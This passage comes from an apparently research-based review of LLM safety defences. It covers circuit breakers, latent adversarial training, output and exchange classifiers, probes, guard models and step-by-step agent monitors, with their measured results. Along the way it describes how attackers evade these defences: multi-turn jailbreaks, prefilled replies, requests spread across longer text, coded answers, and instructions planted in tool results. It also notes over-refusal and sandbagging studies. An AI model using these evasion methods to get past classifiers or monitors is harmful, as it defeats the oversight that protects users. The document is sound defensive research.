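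| Model | Version | Attack success, all ten conditions | Plain requests | Requests in other languages | MT-Bench | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 38.1% | 12.4% | 19.3% | 8.05 | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rerouting | 3.8% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 8.00 | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 76.7% | 57.8% | 34.1% | 7.60 | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Rerouting | 9.8% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 7.53 | 65.4% |

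The harmful set contained no examples of these attacks, so the method transferred to attacks it was not trained on. But the Llama average depends heavily on three conditions in which the attacker writes the start of the reply or changes the model's internal representations. Across the other seven conditions, attack success still fell substantially, from 17.8% to 2.4%, but from a much lower starting point.

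The requests in other languages come closest to an unseen format. The researchers translated harmful requests into six languages and translated the answers back for judging, and they mention no foreign-language examples in their description of the training data. The protection varied by language, with Mistral's rate falling from 50.7% to 6.6% in Italian but only from 31.2% to 12.8% in Thai. These requests were still chat questions, though, and the experiments did not include translating, summarising or completing a program.

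The range of harmful subjects covered in training also affected safety. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model was safest in its own category, and its safety in another category depended largely on how similar the two were. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities transferred better than training on cybercrime alone. So even within chat, the "harmful" representations that training disrupts vary with the subject.

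### Circuit breakers for tool calls

The same paper applies rerouting to tool calls, and the results at first look like transfer from chat to agents. The test gave the model tool definitions and 100 harmful requests, such as one to email someone falsely saying they had won a lottery. In one condition the model could choose whether to call a tool, and in the other the researchers forced its reply to begin with a tool's name.

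| Llama-3-8B version | Harmful requests followed, free choice | Harmful requests followed, forced start | Ordinary tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 82% | 74.8 |
| With a safety instruction in the prompt | 29% | 78% | 72.0 |
| Rerouting | 8% | 14% | 76.0 |

The reduction is large, and ordinary tool use did not get worse, but the training data contained both harmful and harmless tool calls. For the harmful calls, Zou and colleagues took tool definitions from a public collection, had a language model invent harmful requests for them, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce the calls. They put the original, harmless examples in the retain set. They also removed training examples whose wording closely resembled the test requests.

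The experiment therefore tested new requests in a format that was already in the training data. It shows that rerouting can work on tool calls when the harmful set includes them. The researchers report no run without the tool examples, which would have been needed to test whether protection carries over from chat. Their image experiment has the same limitation, because they added harmful image examples to the training data.

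The test also covered only single calls with openly malicious requests, not harm that emerges partway through a task. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes a "circuit breaker" for a related danger, malicious instructions hidden in tool results, but this circuit breaker is a detector that halts the agent and does not retrain the model.

### Over-refusal and incoherent text

Zou and colleagues checked for over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. They counted both stock refusal phrases and improbable text as refusals, because a rerouted model may fail to answer without apologising.

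Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result with a harder test. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, they compared several versions of Llama-3-8B on harmless prompts that look like attacks. They also retrained the circuit-breaker model in their own set-up.

| Llama-3-8B version | Attack success, eight tests | XSTest questions answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
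|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Released circuit-breaker model | 8.0% | 85.8% | 52.4% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| Representation Bending | 3.1% | 84.1% | 89.2% |

Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their retain set, and the released model answered its questions as readily as the original did. It failed to answer almost half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which it had not been trained on. The retrained version avoided most of this loss and was nearly as safe, probably because its training data included prompts from WildJailbreak. Which harmless requests a model still answers therefore seems to depend on the retain set, so a developer who adds circuit breakers would need harmless examples in each task format, much as with refusal training.

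Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's words as well as the model's answer, so a model trained this way might break down while reading a violent passage in a document that someone has pasted in for a legitimate summary. The rulings that Wuhrmann and colleagues used would be a good test of this.

Representation Bending tries to give the model somewhere better to go than random text. Let $v_s$ be the change in the model's representation of safe text since the start of training, and $v_u$ the change for unsafe text. With positive weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the method minimises

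$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|-a\|v_u\|-b\,S+c\,K$$

The first two terms keep safe representations where they were and push unsafe ones away. $S$ measures how similar the new representations of different unsafe prompts are to one another. Rewarding that similarity encourages the model to give these prompts the same response, which in practice should be a refusal. $K$ measures how far the model's word probabilities on safe text have drifted from the original model's.

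This reduced attack success further but did not eliminate incoherent output. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced the new model to begin a harmful answer, it continued with random words that it gave low probabilities. They also report that the method can be sensitive to the weights, and that later training on unsafe data can restore the harmful behaviour.

Meaningless text is about as useless as a refusal to somebody seeking dangerous instructions. But harmless users who trigger it by mistake also get nonsense, with no explanation. The effects are less predictable in an agent. A garbled tool call will often fail to run, but an agent that breaks down halfway through a job may leave a file half edited or a payment unrecorded.

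Rerouting also leaves the underlying ability in place and only blocks access to it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied models that answer certain questions correctly only when given a password, and applied rerouting to the models' answers without the password. Accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of its previous level, and removing the added weights undid the rerouting.

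### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training normally finds inputs that make a model fail and trains the model to handle them. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal representations instead of the input text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

1. **Collect examples.** Each has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$.
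2. **Find the worst disturbance.** With the model fixed, a search looks for a small change $\delta$ to the representation of the request that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
3. **Train against it.** With that change still in place, the model learns to give the refusal.
4. **Preserve ordinary behaviour.** Training on harmless conversations, or a penalty for changing the model's answers to them, limits the side effects.

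If $f$ stands for the earlier layers, $g$ for the later ones and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error in predicting a given response, the search solves

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

and training then changes the model to reduce $\mathcal{L}(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y)$. The bound $\epsilon$ stops the search from replacing the request with something else entirely. In the experiments on Llama models, the search disturbed four layers at once, each with its own bound. An untargeted version looks for any change that makes the refusal less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful answer. It did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

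Rerouting moves the representations of harmful text away from their original direction. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs only the representation of the request and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so there is always a specific response to train toward.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with refusal training on Llama-3-8B, using plain requests and five kinds of attack. Averaging their six results gives an attack success rate of 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training and 1.8% after latent adversarial training. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to requests that another model had rewritten, raising the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while latent adversarial training lowered it to 3.3%. After latent adversarial training, the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style, but its score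 on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The best-performing version also included training that disturbs the numerical encoding of the input words, so the Llama-3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disturbing later layers. This version took about nine times as much computation as refusal training. All the tests were in chat.

The method could in principle help with wrappers. If putting a request inside a program shifts its representation by a small amount, and training has covered shifts of that size and direction, the model should still refuse. A larger shift would fall outside the bound. Nobody can tell in advance which wrappers cause small enough shifts. The search also looks for changes that make a harmful answer likely, and a translation or tool-use task may cause different ones.

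*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later variant in which the disturbance imitates a disguise that makes a harmful request look harmless. The method starts from a direction much like the refusal direction and keeps only the coordinates where harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently. It subtracts the result from the model's internal representation of a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway.

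Because such training can increase over-refusal, Yi and colleagues apply a correction while the model is in use. A simple classifier identifies requests that look harmful but are not, and moves their representations towards those of harmless requests. This correction has the same weakness as the retain set, because it has to recognise harmless requests in any format.

### The same answer after a different beginning

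A language model's representation of each word depends on all the text before it, so the same harmful sentence is represented differently after a blunt question than after a long document or a list of tool results. Rerouting trained on one format transfers to another only if the two representations are similar enough for the training to affect both.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model with automated conversations that approached a harmful subject gradually. These succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured an average success rate of 3.8% for single requests. The two studies used different judges and requests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match their own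 definition of success. They checked five successful conversations by hand and studied those.

The researchers took the harmful answer at the end of each conversation and gave it to the model again, changing only the text before it. The model's representations of the answer were close to those of the harmful training set when the answer came after a direct request, but were mostly among those of the harmless examples when it came after the full conversation. A classifier that was 99.9% accurate on words from single exchanges marked fewer words of the answer as harmful as the researchers restored more of the conversation.

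Putting the whole conversation into one message made almost no difference, so the content of the preceding text evidently mattered more than its division into turns. Other wrappers could cause the same problem, because document tasks and agents also put a lot of innocent-looking text before the harmful part. Five conversations on one small model are weak evidence, but they directly contradict the idea that a harmful output has the same representation however the user obtained it.

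*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) complicates the explanation. It examined three other small models, looking at the end of the user's message instead of at the answer. There, harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they went on, so the models still represented the harm. But the directions that separated harmful from harmless conversations had low to moderate similarity across conversation types, and a direction from one type worked unevenly on another.

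These findings are compatible, because a model may encode the harm in a long conversation along a different direction from the one that training on single requests has disrupted. If so, wider coverage in the harmful set might help. Husieva and Alvarez did not test any defence, so this remains a conjecture.

### What changes when the model has tools

Tool use has a similar effect. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same AgentHarm requests in several settings. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

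| Model | Chat | Tools available, told to reply in text | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The full drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points across the eight models. A system prompt that described the model as an agent had little effect unless the tools were also present. The researchers used a classifier to judge chat replies but a program to detect harmful tool calls, so the sizes of the gaps are approximate. The direction is the same in every model.

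Harmful requests remained easy to distinguish from harmless ones in the models' internal representations, in both chat and tool use, but the models needed a much stronger harm signal to refuse when using tools. Rodríguez and colleagues then switched off the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting. In all seven models where they ran this test, this degraded the signal in that setting more than switching off the other setting's neurons or a matched random group did. Chat and tool use therefore rely on partly different components to represent the same harm.

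*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) used the refusal direction to measure the overlap between chat and agent formats. A direction calculated from chat requests ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 92.7% of the time in chat format and 74.0% of the time in agent format (chance is 50%). A direction calculated from agent requests reached 83.4% in agent format, so part of the drop comes from a difference in direction between the formats and part from a weaker signal in agent requests.

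This suggests that rerouting trained on chat would transfer partly to tool use. It would disrupt the representations that the two formats share but could leave the rest intact. However, neither study applied rerouting, and both looked at how models represent requests, whereas rerouting acts mainly on representations of harmful answers.

Circuit breakers may also act too late to stop a short output. In the examples that Zou and colleagues examined, the representations usually changed before the model wrote anything of its own. When the researchers disguised a key word, the change came only after the model had started writing. That is early enough in a long answer, because the text turns to nonsense before it reaches the dangerous details. But a tool call may consist of just a name and one argument, so the program running the agent could execute it before the disruption has any visible effect.

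Le and colleagues found a similar effect with very short answers. They altered the internal activity of a rerouted model to recover a hidden ability. This recovered 89% of the lost accuracy when only the answer letter was scored. When the model wrote freely, its text scored only 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 for normal output, and the recovery that counted as coherent fell to 35%. Rerouting had damaged the longer text much more than the single letter. The experiment required direct access to the model's internals, so it provides only suggestive evidence about tool calls in normal use.

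Li and colleagues measured a weaker signal of harm in rewritten text, so rerouting trained on plain English might catch some encoded answers and miss others, which would resemble the uneven results on foreign languages.

### Actions that are harmful only in context

The hardest case for the shared-representation assumption is an action that is ordinary in most circumstances. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 such computer tasks in *SEAM*. In one, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One screen shows that the session uses a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the harmless version, the water is at 32 °C and the agent makes the same clicks.

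Suppose a developer puts the hot booking in the harmful set and the cooler one in the retain set. At the final click, the rerouting loss pushes the hot booking's representation away from its original direction, while the retain loss keeps the cooler booking's representation close to the original. Training can satisfy both losses only if the model's representation already combines the facts from the two screens. If it doesn't, the model will either keep making harmful bookings or stop making bookings at all.

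The information is often available to the model, since agents generally recognised the danger when asked about the screens. Yet without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B completed the harmful action in 75.6% of runs when it had to combine the facts itself, and in 22.0% when the user stated the danger in a sentence. Versions of Claude and GPT stayed at or below 3.6%, although three of the five configurations also left much of the harmless work unfinished. Zhou and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether the models' internal representations included the danger when they clicked.

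Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, looked inside models for a related distinction between harmful content, which is visible in the words, and unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits the situation. For example, an agent uses a tool unsafely when it pays an invoice that the user only asked it to review. To isolate unsafe tool use, they used pairs of records with identical messages and final actions that differed only in the tool's description.

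In general-purpose models, a simple internal measurement identified the unsafe member of such a pair up to 98% of the time. The direction used for this measurement was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful content. Noise alone doesn't explain this, since two directions calculated from separate halves of the same kind of example had a similarity of 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another. The pairs cover a narrow kind of unsafe tool use, so other kinds might lie closer to harmful content.

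If the pattern holds more widely, a model could learn to avoid every representation associated with dangerous text and still make an unauthorised payment. A developer could add unsafe actions to the harmful set and matching safe ones to the retain set. The strong internal signal suggests that there would be a representation to reroute. The protection would then come from covering that kind of harm in the training data, as it did in Zou and colleagues' experiment with tool calls.

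## Classifiers that check what the model produces

An output classifier is a separate model or probe that checks the main model's text and can stop a response before the user receives the rest. Unlike refusal training, safety reasoning and circuit breakers, it does not change the main model. If the main model would write dangerous instructions when a user asks for a translation or a program, it still writes them, and the surrounding system withholds the result. Anyone who runs the model without the classifier loses this protection.

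Anthropic turned to classifiers partly because refusals did not reliably carry over between formats. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that in early experiments they trained models to refuse attacks that had previously worked, but the improvement did not reliably extend from text to code.

### When an output check can ignore the wrapper

Let $x$ be a harmful aim, $w$ the wrapper around it and $y$ the model's response. Whether the model refuses depends on both $w$ and $x$, so a new wrapper can weaken the refusal. A classifier that reads only the output estimates

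$$p(\text{harmful}|y)$$

The wrapper does not appear in this expression, so a chat question and a summarising task that produce the same dangerous paragraph get the same score. The wrapper still affects the form of $y$, and the classifier has to recognise dangerous instructions whether they appear in a program's comments or in an essay. But harmful outputs probably vary less than the ways of asking for them. Circuit breakers rely on a similar assumption.

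A classifier can't always judge a response from the output alone. The response may be in a code that makes sense only alongside the user's message. A user may also collect dangerous information in small parts that each look harmless. And whether an action is harmful can depend on facts outside the action. In Zhou and colleagues' spa task, the agent makes the same clicks to book a safe session and a dangerous one. To handle these cases, a classifier also needs the user's message, the earlier responses or the contents of the screen.

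A classifier that checks only the output can also wrongly block a faithful translation of a court ruling that describes violence. The graders in safe-completion training have the same problem.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a beginner would need reliable help with many steps.

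1. **Write the rules.** A "constitution" lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry.
2. **Generate examples.** A model trained only to be helpful writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removes accidental refusals.
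3. **Transform the examples.** The developers translate and paraphrase them, vary the system prompt and apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. This is called data augmentation.
4. **Train an input classifier.** It judges the user's request before the main model answers. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the coded message is about.
5. **Train an output classifier.** It judges the response without the request.

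The output classifier is a streaming classifier, which means that it gives a new score after every token. The developers label each training response only as a whole, so the classifier has to predict from an unfinished response whether the complete one will be harmful. If $z_t$ is its raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ turns that score into a probability, training uses

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{k\leq t}\sigma(z_k)$$

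The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. At first the classifier learns from its score at each token. Later it learns from the highest score so far, which matches how the system uses it, because a single high score ends the response. Suppose the probabilities for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the system stops at 0.6. The user never receives the third token, so its lower probability has no effect.

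A classifier that checks a response as it streams could still stop it only after the user has received harmful text. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 10,000 complete responses to attacks. When only the output classifier caught an attack, they cut the response where that classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attacks, the text before the cut was already harmful.

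### Testing the classifiers with paid attackers

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and estimate that 183 actively took part. The participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten prepared questions about weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on a checklist of relevant details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

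The researchers estimate the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine reports answered more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six by combining several reports.

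Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial success matters less than it seems. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and an unguarded model gives a 95% chance of completing each one. They assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets equally good help on 60% of the steps, and on the rest gets partial help with a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step is then

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

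Over 50 steps, the attacker's chance of finishing is lower by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^{50}$, or about 36,000. People working on real projects can notice and correct their mistakes, so the true reduction would be smaller. The researchers present the calculation only as an illustration.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial service. The red-teaming results therefore show what very strict classifiers can do, but leave open whether a usable version would hold up as well.

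The researchers therefore built a second version that used a smaller model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), a longer list of permitted content and less sensitive thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons. The main model alone gave harmful answers to 86% of a large automated set of jailbreak attempts. Adding the classifiers reduced this to below 5%. The refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Adding examples from the list of permitted content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, much as harmless examples improved refusal training.

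It is less clear how much of the protection came from checking the output. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the safety-trained model had an attack success rate of about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. So the input classifier, which reads the user's request including the wrapper, prevented most of the harmful answers. The researchers give no figure for the output classifier alone, which might have done just as well.

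### Formats in the training data, and harms outside it

The 86% and 5% figures come from attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training. Among the results for Constitutional Classifiers, this is the closest to a test on unseen formats. But it mainly tested the input classifier on unfamiliar text. The output classifier checked the main model's replies, which might resemble that classifier's training data even when the requests were strange.

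The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar attacks often lowered the quality of the model's answers, which made them look more suspicious. The result fits the idea that an output check depends less on how a request is wrapped. But it may not apply to ordinary tasks, because asking a model to summarise a document or finish a program doesn't usually make its answer worse.

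The training data included translated examples, which are different from requests to translate text. The published list of transformations doesn't mention summarising, code completion or tool calls. Anthropic kept some details secret for security, so outsiders can't be sure that the training data left out those formats. Sharma and colleagues tested the system only as a chatbot and call its robustness in other settings an open question.

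The chemical-weapons classifier was deliberately trained to let through everything outside its subject. Its training examples of "harmless" content include dangerous requests about ransomware, counterfeit money and hacking into hospitals, which other safeguards have to handle. If a user asks for a fraudulent letter in the form of a translation, this classifier gives no protection, and the result depends on whether the main model refuses.

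### Judging the response together with the conversation

Further attacks on the system exposed weaknesses you would expect in an output-only check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. Some attackers spread a request over a longer text so that the input classifier found nothing wrong with it. Others got the model to answer in disguised language that looked harmless when read without the question.

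Both attacks made the main model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker who has to disguise an answer may therefore get a worse answer, but better disguises could reduce the loss.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. It can use the question to interpret a coded answer. This gives up part of the original attraction of an output check, because the score now depends on the wrapper as well as the response:

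$$p(\text{harmful}|w,x,y)$$

The added context could also help the classifier handle legitimate documents. An exchange classifier can recognize that a violent passage is a translation of text the user supplied, although whether it should allow the passage depends on its rules and training examples. The same context also creates a new way for an unfamiliar task format to influence the classification.

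The exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier and raised the cost of the safeguards by half. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the exchange classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

### Probes as the first stage

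The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal representations. The main model computes these anyway as it writes, so a probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

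A probe that reacted to every token would raise many false alarms, so the researchers average its raw score over 16 tokens during training. They also change how much each token counts. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, the weight of that token in the training loss is

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\bar z_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. The weights help, for example, when two responses open with the same harmless paragraph and then one becomes dangerous. Equal weights would push the probe to score the shared opening as half dangerous, since one response is labeled harmful and the other harmless. With the unequal weights, a low score on the opening counts for very little, so the probe can keep its score low until the dangerous part. A confident false alarm in a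 harmless response counts heavily, so training corrects it.

In the finished system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{final}=0.55\,z_{probe}+0.45\,z_{classifier}$$

The probe and the classifier together did better on recorded attacks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems tested. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column gives each system's cost relative to the original design, which is set at 100.

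| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts by red-teamers | Serious attacks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

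The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, and this saving is well supported. The gain in safety is much less certain. The counts of successful attacks being compared are only 13, 2, 5 and 1, so chance could explain a good part of the differences, and the main model, the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no participant got the final system to answer all eight questions. The two-stage system without a probe also withstood its bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

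Refusals of ordinary requests fell less than the headline comparison implies. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but when they rebuilt and tested the older design, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests. The final system also refused slightly more ordinary requests than either exchange-classifier system without a probe.

Using a probe as the first stage creates a particular risk for unfamiliar formats, because the better classifier never receives a harmful exchange that the probe misses. The studies of internal representations give some reason for concern, since measures of harm built from short chat exchanges worked less well in agent format and in long conversations. Anthropic's probe may do better because it reads every layer and learned from more varied data, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for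 documents, code and tools.

### Classifiers that reason before they judge

A classifier can also write its reasoning before giving a verdict. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested this with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or response is harmful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a public safety dataset, once with verdicts alone and once with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to explain each verdict.

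The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful items that the model flags) as $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$.

| Guard model | Standard safety tests | Tests with new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Full reasoning | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.7% | 85.5% |
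| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.6% | 86.8% |

Reasoning made little difference on the standard tests. It helped more when the guard had to apply rules that weren't in its training data, such as a policy that allows graphic descriptions in legal work. The Swiss court needs a rule like that. A guard that reasons about a written policy could accept the translation of a violent ruling for the court and block the same text in a children's app, without retraining.

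The guard trained in both modes did as well on the standard tests without reasoning as with it. Like the experiments on safety reasoning in the main model, this suggests that training on written reasoning can improve a model's judgement even when it gives its verdict without writing any.

Full reasoning increased the time per check by 170.7%, and a single sentence of reasoning increased it by 34.9%. The slower check took only about a twentieth of a second on the researchers' hardware, but a streaming system that wrote out its reasoning after every token would be far too slow. Reasoning is more practical as a second stage or as a check on a finished response.

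The tests included new policies but no new task formats. They all used English prompts and conversations, so they don't show whether reasoning would help a guard detect harm in a program or a series of tool calls.

### Monitors that check an agent step by step

For an agent, the "output" that needs checking is a growing record of messages, tool calls and results. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROACT-Agent*, trained a monitor that reads the whole record each time the agent is about to take another step. If $x$ is the user's request, $a_i$ the agent's actions and $o_i$ the results, the monitor's input after $t$ steps is

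$$P_t=(x,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_t,o_t)$$

The monitor, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, decides whether the agent may continue. Its first check covers only the request, so it can stop an openly malicious task before the agent does anything. Later checks can catch a danger that appears partway through, which a model can't learn to do from the refusals in the AgentAlign data. To make training data, Jia and colleagues split finished records into successive stages and had several language models judge each one. They removed everything after the first unsafe point, because a working monitor would have ended the task there.

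In their most useful test, they trained the monitor on records from AgentAlign and another dataset, ToolSafety, then tested it on 3,396 stages from two collections not used in training. The table compares it with Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, and TS-Guard, a competing agent monitor. The "exact stopping point" column gives the share of unsafe tasks in which the monitor allowed every stage before the first unsafe one and stopped there.

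| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 76.7% | 66.8% | 71.4% | 58.0% |
| TS-Guard | 74.8% | 69.9% | 72.3% | 60.4% |
| PROACT-Agent | 95.5% | 87.7% | 91.5% | 90.6% |

The monitor caught 96.2% of unsafe stages on new tasks from familiar sources. When the tasks came from unfamiliar sources, the share it missed roughly tripled, from 3.8% to 12.3%, though it still caught 87.7%.

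The monitor's advantage over the other two is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues used those two as released, without training them on the new data, so the comparison combines differences in method with differences in training. Language models also labeled both the training and the test data, so a monitor trained on those labels is tested on the same idea of "unsafe" that it learned. The researchers did not have several people check where the unsafe points should fall.

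The monitor also ran with a live agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, workplace and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the tool results. Across 10,439 cases, the attackers succeeded 20.82% of the time without the monitor and 0.40% with it. The users in these tasks have legitimate aims, so the result doesn't measure how well the monitor stops a malicious user. In a separate check on 97 tasks with no attack, the monitor wrongly stopped seven.

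The monitor runs after a tool has returned its result and before the agent's next step, so it can't take back an email that the agent has just sent. Preventing the first harmful action would require checking the model's proposed call before the software carries it out, without knowing the call's result. The tests also didn't include an agent that works from screenshots, since the unfamiliar collections and AgentDojo give the monitor text records of tool calls.

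### A million harmless requests

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a classifier wrongly flags. Even a very small rate matters when a service handles many requests. Suppose a million harmless requests arrive in a day and the rate is 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system. The classifier wrongly stops

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.0005=500$$

of them. At 0.38%, it would stop 3,800. The prototype's 44% would have meant 440,000.

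If 100 harmful requests arrive on the same day and the classifier catches 95 of them, it raises 595 alarms in total at the 0.05% rate. Of these, 500, or 84%, concern harmless users, so a company that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people. Most alarms are wrong even though the classifier is right about 99.95% of harmless requests, because harmful requests are so rare.

The errors are also more common on some kinds of questions than others. The 2025 classifier that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26.05% of those in a graduate-level test. Working chemists might therefore have about a quarter of their questions blocked, though students asking about homework would hardly notice the errors.

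Agents make the problem worse because a monitor checks them repeatedly. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-step task is

$$1-0.9995^{50}\approx2.5\%$$

That would interrupt about 25,000 tasks in a million. In the AgentDojo test, seven of 97 tasks were wrongly stopped, which would correspond to about 72,000 in a million, although 97 tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

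### What developers deploy in late 2026

A classifier can change a product without changing the model, as Anthropic's releases show. In June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some safeguards lifted. Fable's safeguards cover certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 follow the same arrangement, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

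When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of simply refusing. A user whose request is wrongly flagged then gets a somewhat worse answer, which is usually better than none. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate, because one session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects.

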